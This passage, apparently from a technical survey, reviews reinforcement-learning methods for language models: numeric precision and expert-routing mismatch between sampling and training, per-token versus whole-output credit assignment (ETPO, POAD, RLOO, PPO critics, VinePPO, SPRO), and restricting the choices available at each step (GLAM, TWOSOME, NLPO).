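| BF16, GRPO with capped per-token correction | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with whole-output correction, discarding extreme ratios | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, policy gradient with the exact whole-output ratio | 99% | Stable and fast |

The last result matches the formula c^l, since a product of thousands of ratios is usable if each ratio is close enough to 1. Under FP16, the tested algorithms performed almost identically, which suggests that many of their differences under BF16 came from how well each handled the mismatch. Training in BF16 was also stable when sampling used 32-bit numbers, but sampling then took nearly three times as long.

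Rounding may not fully explain the instability, because the size of the mismatch changes during training. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient noise and software mismatch increase together, and proposes lowering the learning rate on a schedule to control both. This is compatible with the VeXact experiments. Noisy updates could move the model to parameters where rounding matters more, and the growing mismatch could then make later updates worse.

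### Changing experts

Mixture-of-experts models amplify small rounding differences. If two experts have almost equal scores, such a difference can make the router pick a different one, and the token then passes through a different part of the network.

Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then processed the same text in Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was about 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts to choose between. Making Megatron use SGLang's expert choices, a method called Rollout Routing Replay, reduced the divergence to 0.00075.

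They then trained two versions of the model for up to 180 steps, taking one update step per batch. Each score is the best average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO with capped per-token correction | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO with Rollout Routing Replay | 71.8 | None |
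| Pretrained only | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Pretrained only | GRPO with capped per-token correction | 69.2 | None |
| Pretrained only | GRPO with Rollout Routing Replay | 70.7 | None |

After step 60 of the first run, more than 10% of tokens had probabilities that differed at least twofold between the two programs. With Rollout Routing Replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. The method also prevented a collapse around step 90 in a multi-turn programming task, and slowed training by only about 3%.

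Later results are less consistent. In Zheng and colleagues' on-policy runs, Rollout Routing Replay reduced the mismatch but didn't improve scores, and it didn't prevent collapse without the per-token correction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short to reveal the method's drawbacks, and that their own 8-bit sampling was a harder test. *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but the reward curve was the same with and without it. Changes in which experts are used can cause collapse, but some runs tolerate the mismatch, and others need further corrections.

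## Is it better to credit each token or to score the whole output?

When every token in an output gets the same advantage, updates become noisier as outputs get longer. An algorithm that could identify which tokens affected the result could update only those. Two methods from 2024, ETPO and POAD, assign credit to each token, and both were also proposed as remedies for the exponential number of outputs. In the same year, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that scoring the whole output is simpler and works at least as well. Later experiments on long reasoning help explain the disagreement, because they measured how well an algorithm can evaluate an unfinished output.

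### How much noise could accurate credit remove?

Suppose an algorithm had the exact probability of success after every prefix. A token's advantage would be how much it changed that probability. The household agent might have a 50% chance of finding food before it writes anything, and the same chance after "walk to the", since the next word could be "kitchen" or "garage". If "kitchen" guarantees success, it gets an advantage of 0.5 and the other three tokens get zero, whereas a shared advantage would give 0.5 to all four.

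The noise in an update depends on the sum of the squared advantages, which is 0.25 with exact credit and 1 with shared credit. In general, exact per-token advantages are uncorrelated and add up to the reward minus its expected value, so

E[A₁² + A₂² + … + Aₗ²] = Var(R)

Here Aₜ is the advantage of token t, R is the reward and l is the output length. With a shared advantage, the sum is l × Var(R). If all tokens had gradients of similar size, exact credit would therefore stop the noise from growing with length. The actual reduction in noise is smaller, because the tokens that determine the result are usually uncertain ones, which have larger gradients than near-certain tokens.

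Neither sum contains the vocabulary size or the number of possible outputs. Per-token credit can reduce noise, but only if the algorithm estimates the value of each prefix well.

### ETPO

Wen and colleagues introduced ETPO (entropy-regularized token-level policy optimization) in February 2024. It trains a second network to predict each candidate token's Q-value, the future reward to expect if the model chooses that token and then continues as usual. These Q-values are "soft", meaning they subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model.

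ETPO stores past outputs and updates the Q-network on random samples of them. The update for every token before the last is

Q(s, y₁…yⱼ) ← E[Q(s, y₁…yⱼ₊₁)] − β × KL

and the update for the last token is

Q(s, y₁…yₗ) ← r + γ × (E[Q(s′, y′₁)] − β × KL)

Here, s is the input, y₁…yⱼ is the output so far, and r is the reward for the complete output. The next input is s′, and y′₁ is the first token of the next output. E averages over the current model's probabilities for the next token, KL measures how far those probabilities are from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The discount factor γ appears only in the second update, so ETPO discounts between outputs but not within them.

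The reward first changes the Q-value of the last token, then those of earlier tokens, one at a time. If "walk to the kitchen" leads to food, the first update raises the Q-value of "kitchen". A later update raises the Q-value of "the", which is an average over the tokens that could follow it, and further updates eventually raise the Q-value of "walk".

The language model then moves one gradient step towards a target distribution:

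π*(token) ∝ ρ(token) × exp(Q(token) / β)

ρ is the original model's probability, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the original model finds "kitchen" and "garage" equally likely after "walk to the", their Q-values are 0.9 and 0.4, and β is 0.5. The target makes "kitchen" about 2.7 times as likely as "garage". ETPO adjusts the probabilities of all 32,016 tokens this way, including those the model didn't sample. Wen and colleagues prove that these per-token updates lead to the same optimum as updates to whole outputs.

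In the experiments, CodeLlama-7B wrote classifiers for 14 small datasets. The reward was the classifier-quality score described earlier if the program ran, and −1 if it crashed. After a crash, the model could read the error message and try again, up to five attempts in total. On a dataset called Balance Scale, the first program scored 0.75 with a random forest, and by the 496th interaction the model had found a neural network that scored 0.93.

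| Method | Best score within 500 interactions, average over 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B without training | 0.7965 |
| GPT-4 without training | 0.7973 |
| CodeLlama-7B with action-level PPO | 0.8005 |
| CodeLlama-7B with ETPO | 0.8090 |
| ETPO, trained without second attempts | 0.8037 |
| ETPO, with a 1% discount between tokens | 0.8015 |

ETPO did better than PPO on 13 datasets and tied on the 14th. But the average gap was only 0.0085, while scores typically varied by 0.013 to 0.016 between splits of the same data. More than a third of the gap comes from Balance Scale, which has only 125 examples. The best score is also a coarse measure. On seven datasets, PPO and the discounted version of ETPO had identical averages and standard deviations, probably because they found the same or equivalent programs.

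Wen and colleagues also tracked average reward during training on four of the datasets, which gives better evidence about stability. PPO improved faster at first but became unstable later, while ETPO improved more gradually and ended higher. They attribute both differences to credit assignment. PPO passes the reward to every token at once, so early tokens learn quickly, but tokens that made no difference also get credit.

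This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Unlike ordinary PPO, ETPO also reuses stored samples, predicts a value for every candidate token, and updates the full next-token distribution. Action-level PPO also uses importance ratios for whole outputs, which can vary widely when outputs are long.

The ablations in the appendix changed the discount and the number of attempts, but none tested ETPO with whole outputs as actions or PPO with per-token credit. The experiment therefore can't show that reducing the number of actions from |V|^l to |V| × l made training more stable.

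### POAD and the discounting error

Wen and colleagues' May 2024 paper is mainly about discounting between tokens. Developers usually discount an agent's future reward so that finishing a task sooner is worth more. If the discount also applies within an output, early tokens lose credit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first token of a 128-token program gets credit for only about 0.15% of the reward.

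The discount can change which output has the highest value. Suppose the discount is 0.95 per token, a four-token command earns 0.8, and a ten-token command earns 1. At the first token, their values are 0.8 × 0.95³ = 0.69 and 0.95⁹ = 0.63, so the worse command gets the higher value because it is shorter.

POAD (policy optimization with action decomposition) adds per-token credit to PPO without this error. Its critic predicts V, the expected future reward after each prefix. For every token before the last, the corrected update, or backup, is

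V(s, y₁…yⱼ) ← V(s, y₁…yⱼ₊₁)

and for the last token it is

V(s, y₁…yₗ) ← r + γ × V(s′)

For example, suppose the agent always writes "walk to the kitchen" and then "open the fridge", and finds food after the second command. With γ = 0.95, the value is 1 after every token of the second command and 0.95 after every token of the first. If the discount applied between all seven tokens, the value after "walk" would be only 0.74.

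Wen and colleagues found that both POAD and an action-level method performed much worse when they removed every discount, although doing so also treats all tokens equally. Without a discount between commands, an agent that takes 50 steps to finish can get as much reward as one that takes five.

The researchers tested POAD with Llama 2 7B in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, and VirtualHome, a simulated home. The action-level baseline was TWOSOME, which chooses from a fixed list of commands. Averaged over three seeds, POAD performed at least as well as TWOSOME by the end of training. It also learned faster and varied less between seeds. A naive per-token version, which applies a discount between the tokens within a command, did worse than POAD. As the theory predicts, this version fell further behind in VirtualHome as the researchers lowered that discount factor from 0.95 to 0.5.

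The three models trained to heat a pancake then attempted six similar tasks, such as heating a pizza or doing laundry. All three completed every task within the 50-step limit, while the untrained model succeeded 15% to 61% of the time. POAD earned the highest return on five of the six tasks. Since every attempt by the trained models succeeded, the higher return means POAD generally needed fewer steps.

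In a third environment, CodeLlama-7B wrote classifiers in programs of up to 128 tokens. POAD learned faster than the naive version and reached higher final scores on all six datasets. The gap was larger than in the household tasks, as we would expect if the error grows with output length.

In the published version of their paper, *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues also removed the discount between tokens from ArCHer, which uses several value networks. ArCHer's performance improved but was still worse than POAD's. The same correction helped two different algorithms, which is good evidence that developers shouldn't discount within an output.

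The evidence that POAD solves the problem of exponentially many outputs is much weaker. Overcooked and VirtualHome offer only about ten commands per state, so the action-level baseline was never tested on an exponentially large set. The programming task allowed free text, but it had no action-level baseline because TWOSOME needs a list of commands. On that task, POAD outperformed another per-token method that used the same tokens and vocabulary.

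### Whole-output training on short replies

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two definitions of an action more directly. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to hold helpful and harmless conversations. They argued that the whole output should count as one action because a learned model of human preferences scored only the complete output.

Their whole-output method was REINFORCE with the average of past rewards as its baseline. The per-token version, which they call vanilla policy gradient, used a critic to predict a separate baseline for each prefix and counted only the drift penalties that came after each token. As explained earlier, the updates would have been identical without these two differences. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether a learned baseline for each prefix improves on the average of past rewards.

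REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates k replies to the same input and uses the other replies as the baseline for each one:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other k − 1 replies)

RLOO resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each reply's baseline is the average reward of the other replies. Because the baseline excludes the reply's own reward, subtracting it doesn't change the average update. If one household command out of four finds food, the successful command gets an advantage of 1 and the others get −1/3 each.

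The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred each trained model's reply to a reference reply.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversation (Pythia) | Conversation (Llama) | Average length (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| Per-token policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| Whole-output REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
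| RLOO, 2 replies per input | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 tokens |
| RLOO, 4 replies per input | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |

Whole-output REINFORCE matched or slightly beat the per-token version in all three settings, so the critic provided no measurable benefit. RLOO outperformed both, but its results are weaker evidence for how to define an action, because it also compares several replies to each input.

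PPO's poor results may have more to do with how it used its critic. PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up changes in the critic's predictions:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in predicted reward caused by one token, except at the last token, where it is the actual reward minus the last prediction. With λ = 0, a token gets credit only for its own δ. With λ = 1, its advantage is the final reward minus the reward predicted before the token. A lower λ reduces noise but makes the advantage depend more on the critic's predictions.

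When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ on the Llama conversation task, training reward was highest at 1 and fell with each reduction to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Turning off PPO's clipping did no harm. They concluded that there is little need to reduce noise by introducing bias when the language model is well initialised.

This conclusion is well supported for short replies with one score at the end. The noise from sharing one advantage across all tokens grows with the length of the reply, so replies of 17 to 61 tokens are a mild test. Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't study tasks with intermediate rewards.

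### Why do critics fail on long outputs?

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary PPO failed outright on reasoning tasks with thousands of tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the required format, then trained it with PPO on competition mathematics. Soon after PPO training began, the outputs became much shorter and accuracy fell, which the researchers traced to two faults in the critic.

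The first fault came from initialising the critic from a reward model, as developers often do. A reward model has learned to score complete answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's predictions rise as the text gets longer, even if the reasoning isn't getting better. If the prediction rises by 0.01 with each of 100 tokens and λ = 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of about 0.2 and the last gets 0.01. Training therefore favours early tokens over late ones, which Yuan and colleagues identify as the cause of the shorter outputs. PPO's 16.5-token replies in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues may have had a similar cause, but neither group tested this.

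The second fault was that λ also weakened the critic's learning signal. At λ = 0.95, only 0.6% of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 positions before the end, and almost none reaches a token 1,000 positions before it. The critic has to learn the rest from its own predictions at later tokens, which are inaccurate at first. The arithmetic is the same as for POAD's discounting error, but a discount between tokens changes the values that a perfect critic would predict, whereas a low λ only makes those values harder to learn.

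Yuan and colleagues corrected both faults. They first trained the critic for 100 steps on outputs from a frozen model. During reinforcement learning, they used λ = 1 for the critic's training targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The table shows AIME accuracy with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Corrected PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
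| Corrected PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Corrected PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Corrected PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The last two rows differ from the result for short replies, where λ = 1 was best. Even with a corrected critic, PPO performed worse than GRPO at λ = 1, but better at a slightly lower λ. This fits the prediction that noise reduction matters more for long outputs. But the experiments with short and long outputs also used different models, rewards and critic training, so length may not fully explain the difference.

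With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the corrected PPO reached 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. But the two methods scored almost the same on science questions (48.8% against 49.4%) and programming problems (12.8 against 12.6). Most of the training data was mathematical, so a critic may need training on a subject before its value estimates there are useful.

The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that 150 steps caused overfitting. Using a critic therefore means training another network and tuning more settings.

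*VAPO* (2025), a later method for long reasoning, kept both corrections. It also adjusts λ to the length of each output, according to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025). A fixed λ of 0.95 gives most of the weight to changes within about 20 tokens, which covers a whole household command but only about a sentence of a long solution.

### Estimating values with extra rollouts

VinePPO avoids the critic's errors by having the model continue the same unfinished text several times and using the average reward as the estimate of that text's value. If four of nine continuations of "walk to the" lead to food, and eight of nine do once "kitchen" is added, then "kitchen" gets an advantage of 8/9 − 4/9 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

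*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used extra rollouts to estimate values in mathematical reasoning, but didn't train on those rollouts. To save computation, it estimated values only between reasoning steps and gave all tokens in a step the same advantage.

The VinePPO paper measured how accurate an ordinary PPO critic was, using DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. It treated the average of 256 rollouts from each prefix as that prefix's true value. The critic's accuracy rose during training, but at best only 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. VinePPO's nine-rollout estimates were within the same margin 70% to 90% of the time.

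The critic was even worse at comparing steps. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training. Its errors also grew as solutions progressed. The researchers think this is because early steps resemble the training data, while later ones are more varied.

The standard check, explained variance, had not revealed the problem. It measures how much of the variation in rewards the critic predicts, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A critic can probably score this high by recognising which problems are easy, without knowing which step in a solution helped. Credit assignment requires knowing which step helped, so a developer who checks only explained variance may trust a critic that is no use for it.

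VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It used the settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates. PPO and VinePPO had the same vocabulary and possible outputs, so the improvement over PPO must have come from more accurate credit.

| | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
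|---|---|---|
| Slowdown per training iteration, compared with PPO | Up to 5 times | Up to 2 times |
| Reduction in training steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time to match it | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

These time savings may not carry over to much longer outputs. Suppose a solution has ten equal steps, and the model generates nine continuations after every step but the last. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original solution, together they add as many tokens as about 40 complete outputs. With 100 steps, they add as many as about 445. The models in these experiments wrote fairly short solutions, whereas current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

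The comparison with GRPO and RLOO also favours VinePPO in one respect. Every method trained on 64 outputs per question, but this number doesn't include VinePPO's extra rollouts. GRPO could have used the same amount of generated text to enlarge its groups. In the ten-step example, the formula for the sum of squared advantages implies that nine rollouts per prefix reduce the noise to about a third. Forty additional complete outputs would reduce it much further, although the model would also have to train on all of them. A test that gives VinePPO and GRPO equal computing time on long outputs would be more informative than the comparison with PPO.

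### Why group-based methods spread

GRPO and RLOO use the same kind of estimate as VinePPO, but only for the empty prefix. The average reward of a group estimates the model's chance of success from the prompt alone. This takes little extra compute because the rollouts used for the baseline are also training examples.

Using a critic takes more memory than scoring the whole output. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO can need up to four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy, the reward model and the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes. A program that checks answers can replace the reward model, and the frozen copy is unnecessary without a drift penalty. With both removed, GRPO needs only the policy, while PPO also needs the critic.

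GRPO also had a prominent success in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, when ordinary PPO was failing on long outputs. In practice, many developers had to choose between PPO with a critic that needed special treatment and GRPO, which worked with a group average instead of a critic.

Shared credit also works better than expected because its errors are mostly random. A token that makes no difference appears in both successful and failed outputs, so its positive and negative advantages tend to cancel over many samples. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success. For these steps, a biased critic can be worse than a shared advantage because the critic's errors may be in the same direction each time.

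Some researchers have tried to add per-token credit to GRPO without a critic or extra rollouts. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, take it from the policy itself. Their method, SPRO, adds up how much more likely each token has become since training began:

Cₜ = β × Σ log(π(yⱼ) / π₀(yⱼ)), summed over tokens 1 to t

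Here π is the current model, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β is a weight. SPRO subtracts the group's average C at the same token position from each token's C, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage. SPRO's reported test accuracy was 12.9% higher than GRPO's, and it matched GRPO's performance with 29% as many GPU hours. It also kept entropy higher and produced shorter answers.

The theory behind SPRO is less convincing than these results. Wu and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, and they use that function to assign credit. But it need not match the reward for the actual task. For example, a model that has learned a bad habit is optimal for a reward function that rewards the habit. SPRO's extra term also has the opposite sign to the usual drift penalty, so it can reinforce changes that training has already made, whether or not they helped.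 SPRO also compares outputs at the same token position, even though the 50th token may belong to the setup of one solution and the conclusion of another.

### When is per-token credit worth its cost?

For outputs of a few dozen tokens with one score at the end, a critic is hard to justify. In the best direct comparison, per-token baselines gave no benefit, and comparing several outputs helped much more. A developer with spare computation should probably generate more outputs per input before adding a critic.

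The case for per-token credit is stronger when outputs are long and a few steps decide the result. The corrected PPO's ten-point lead on AIME shows that a critic can be worth training, at least in mathematics. But this depends on training the critic on the policy's own outputs and checking that it can rank alternative steps. A developer can check the ranking on a small sample of prefixes, with a few hundred rollouts from each, before deciding whether to train with the critic.

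Extra rollouts suit tasks with few steps and continuations that take little compute to generate. They are less practical for agents, because the developer would have to restore the environment at every step, and for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Other methods reduce noise with less compute. For example, the weighted baseline that Li, Xu and colleagues proposed needs neither a critic nor extra rollouts, though it doesn't identify the useful tokens.

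Per-token credit doesn't help a model find its first success. If a model almost never solves a task, nearly all the continuations from its prefixes fail. VinePPO then estimates every value as zero, so every advantage is zero, and the model learns no more than it would from a GRPO group in which every output failed. A critic trained on the same failures has no better information. Finer credit helps a model learn from its successes, but a model that rarely succeeds needs easier starting points, intermediate rewards or a different way of searching.

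## Does restricting the choices at each step make training more stable?

A developer can also shrink the action space by limiting the model to a list of valid commands, or by applying a mask, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero. Such restrictions clearly help a network that starts with no knowledge of language. They help a pretrained model less, because it already gives most options almost no probability. In experiments with pretrained models, restrictions improved accuracy modestly, and there is only indirect evidence that they made training more stable.

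### Choosing from a list of commands

Many simulated environments accept only a few commands. GLAM, a method that Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, makes a language model choose from a list of them. The model doesn't write a command. It computes the probability that it would have written each command on the list, and GLAM rescales these probabilities to add up to one:

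P(a | x) = π(a | x) / Σ π(a′ | x), summed over the commands a′ on the list

Here x is the input and π(a | x) is the product of the token probabilities of command a. If the list contains only "walk to the kitchen", with a probability of 0.13, and "open the fridge", with 0.02, the agent chooses them 87% and 13% of the time. This excludes the other 85% of the probability, which the model had spread over all other strings. Each command is still one whole-output action, but the agent has only two to choose from.

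Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million parameters, in a grid world where an agent follows instructions to do things like fetch an object or unlock a door. The agent had six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up". Its average success rate over four seeds reached 80% after 250,000 steps. A version of the same network that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps.

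They then varied the number of commands available on a navigation task that needs only three. Adding three or six useless ones, such as "sleep", made no difference to the pretrained model but slowed the other agents. Nine commands is still a very small action space, and each result comes from two seeds. But the results fit the argument that the number of options matters little to a model that already assigns low probability to most of them.

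Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which they replaced the model's output layer, which scores about 32,000 tokens, with a new layer that scores only the six commands. Without pretraining, a network learned with the small layer but failed to learn in the time available with the full one. The pretrained model learned quickly with its original layer, but with the small layer it needed about 250,000 steps to overtake the networks that had no pretraining. Carta and colleagues suggest that the model's internal states suited the original layer, so a new one had to learn to interpret them.

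### Instability with a short list

TWOSOME, the baseline in the POAD experiments, applies the same approach to LLaMA-7B. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that GLAM's formula favours short commands, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. This problem had not arisen in GLAM because its commands were all of similar length.

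TWOSOME corrects for length by dividing each command's log-probability by its number of words, W:

P(a | x) = exp(log π(a | x) / W(a)) / Σ exp(log π(a′ | x) / W(a′))

The sum again runs over the valid commands. Suppose the agent can choose between "walk to the kitchen", with a probability of 0.13, and "sit", with 0.2. Under GLAM's formula, the agent would choose "walk to the kitchen" 39% of the time. With the correction, the score of "walk to the kitchen" is the fourth root of 0.13, or 0.6, and the agent chooses it 75% of the time.

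Tan and colleagues also tried dividing a word's log-probability by its number of tokens, but this overcorrects when a word has several tokens. LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first usually had a probability of up to 20%, and the second then had 90% to 99%. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.95, dividing by the number of tokens raises the word's score from 0.095 to 0.31, even though "op" was almost certain to follow "ch".

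The comparison of the three formulas used two tasks in Overcooked and two in VirtualHome, with three seeds each. Dividing by words led to the best policy in all four tasks. Dividing by tokens also avoided the worst instability but learned more slowly in Overcooked. Without correction, the agent learned quickly at first, but its performance dropped suddenly in three of the four tasks. All three versions chose from the same commands, so the number of actions can't explain these drops.

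The correction may also have helped by making the agent explore more. Dividing by the number of words makes the commands' probabilities more even, as a higher sampling temperature would. If one four-word command is ten times as likely as another, the correction reduces the ratio to 1.8. The policy is then less likely to settle early on one command. The comparison of the three formulas doesn't separate the effect of more exploration from the effect of removing length bias.

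A short list also didn't prevent other kinds of instability. Tan and colleagues found that taking several update steps on the same samples made training unstable, so they used each sample once. They also left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because this could make the policy change too much between updates.

The restriction mattered much more for a conventional PPO agent that started without a language model. In VirtualHome, this agent learned nothing until Tan and colleagues masked the commands unrelated to the task. With the mask, it mastered one of the two tasks but still failed the other.

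### What a list costs

To choose one command, GLAM and TWOSOME must compute the probability of every command on the list. Carta and colleagues divided this work among several copies of the model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training a small agent from scratch takes far less time and compute than fine-tuning a language model.

*Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024) reduces the computation by numbering the options. The input contains the list, for instance "1. walk to the kitchen; 2. open the fridge", and the model outputs the number of its choice as a single token. A mask removes every token that doesn't stand for an option, so the choice is always valid.

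They estimate the saving by counting comparisons between tokens, which grow with the square of the text's length in a transformer. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, an input of about 500 tokens came with about 500 valid commands of five tokens each. Processing the input again with each command takes about 128 million comparisons (500 × 505²), while processing it once with the whole list takes 9 million (3,000²).

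However, this estimate assumes that the model reprocesses the input for every command. If the software stores the computation for the shared input, scoring all 500 commands takes only about 1.5 million comparisons, which is fewer than numbering requires, though numbering is still simpler.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and it completed 74% of its ALFWorld attempts. They first used supervised training on examples from GPT-4, then reinforcement learning, with a second model commenting on the situation before each choice. The success rate was 66% without the second model and 0% with reinforcement learning but no supervised examples. None of these comparisons removes the numbering, so they don't show how much the numbering helped.

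A policy trained to choose from a list of commands can also come to depend on their wording. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the trained agent's success rate fell by 87%. Replacing the objects' names with invented words lowered it by only 13%.

Lists are impractical for open-ended text because there are too many valid outputs and nobody knows them in advance. If a program had just 50 points with two sensible continuations each, a complete list would have 2^50, or about 10^15, entries. For a mathematics problem, a developer would have to solve the problem before listing its valid solutions.

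### Restricting the vocabulary

When the output is open-ended, the developer can restrict individual tokens instead. Early studies tested this on models much weaker than current ones. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) describes TrufLL, a method that trains a network from random parameters. At each position, the network can choose only words to which a separate language model gives enough probability.

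The task was to write a question that fits a given picture and a given answer, such as "black". A question earned a reward if a separate question-answering model gave the intended answer. The table shows how often that happened in two datasets. One contains simple geometric scenes and has a vocabulary of 86 words, and the other contains photographs and has a vocabulary of 14,810.

| Training method | 86 words | 14,810 words |
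|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no mask | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| From scratch, drift penalty towards a model trained on similar questions | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| From scratch, mask from a general language model | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| From scratch, mask from a model trained on similar questions | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Trained on example questions first, then reinforcement learning without a mask | 0.44 | 0.41 |

A network with random parameters failed to learn without the mask but learned with it. Learning without a mask was poor even with 86 words, so a large vocabulary wasn't the only obstacle. A vocabulary of 86 words still allows about 5 × 10^38 possible questions of 20 words. But on the photographs, a network that had first learned from example questions did better without a mask than any network trained from scratch with one. A mask can therefore supply some of the knowledge that earlier training provides, and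 a model that already has this knowledge needs the mask less.

Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) tested vocabulary size more directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained models on example translations into English, then improved them with reinforcement learning. Some models had an output vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens, and others had 1,000. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

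| Source language | Large vocabulary, before → after | Small vocabulary, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 → 25.67 | 21.83 → 23.23 |
| Czech | 15.16 → 15.33 | 13.79 → 14.62 |
| Russian | 16.67 → 16.90 | 14.63 → 15.73 |
| Turkish | 12.76 → 12.98 | 10.37 → 11.96 |

Reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 points with the small vocabulary and 0.3 with the large one. This supports the view that vocabulary size itself can slow learning. The number of possible outputs may not explain the difference, because a small vocabulary splits words into more pieces, so the same sentence needs more tokens. If a sentence took 30 tokens with the small vocabulary and 20 with the large one, there would be about 10^90 possible outputs with either.

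But the models with small vocabularies started 1.4 to 3.2 points lower, which left them more room to improve. They still finished behind in all four languages, so a developer who wants the best translations would choose the large vocabulary.

Yehudai and colleagues also helped the model learn about many tokens at once without removing any. They took the output layer's parameters from BERT, a Google language model that represents related words by similar numbers, and kept them fixed. An update that favours one word then also tends to favour related words. After reinforcement learning, the average score was 1.5 points higher than without BERT's parameters. About 1.1 points of this difference existed before reinforcement learning began, so most of the benefit came from a better starting point.

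Their simulation isolates the effect of sharing by giving every run the same 4,000 options, made up of ten distinct actions copied 400 times each. The network learned faster when all copies of an action started with the same parameters, so the speed of learning depended on whether the network could treat equivalent options alike.

### A mask that changes during training

Ramamurthy and colleagues proposed natural language policy optimization (NLPO) as a remedy for the instability that they blamed on large vocabularies. It extends PPO with a mask that comes from an older copy of the model:

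1. Make a copy of the current model.
2. At each position, let the copy rank the tokens by probability, and keep the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. This is called top-p sampling.
3. Generate text with the current model, with the probability of every other token set to zero.
4. Update the model and its critic as in PPO, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
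5. After a fixed number of updates, replace the copy with the current model.

Suppose the copy gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.5, "garage" 0.3 and "garden" 0.15 after "walk to the". With p = 0.9, only these three tokens remain. If an update makes the current model favour "fridge", it can't write "fridge" until the next copy is made. This delay limits how quickly the model can move towards strange text that happens to score well. The drift penalty has a similar purpose, but it always compares the current model with the starting model, whereas the copy gradually learns the task.

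Ramamurthy and colleagues tested NLPO on tasks such as summarising news and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. In the film-review task, PPO could reach high rewards without the drift penalty, but its text became less natural. With the penalty, NLPO combined high reward with natural text better than PPO. They report that, overall, NLPO was more stable than PPO and performed better in automatic and human evaluations.

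These results support masking for the models of 2022, but they don't confirm that vocabulary size caused the instability. Removing unlikely tokens makes text more natural almost by definition, even if it doesn't improve learning. A model with 220 million parameters, trained on examples and then with NLPO, also outperformed one with 3 billion parameters trained only on examples. That comparison shows the value of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

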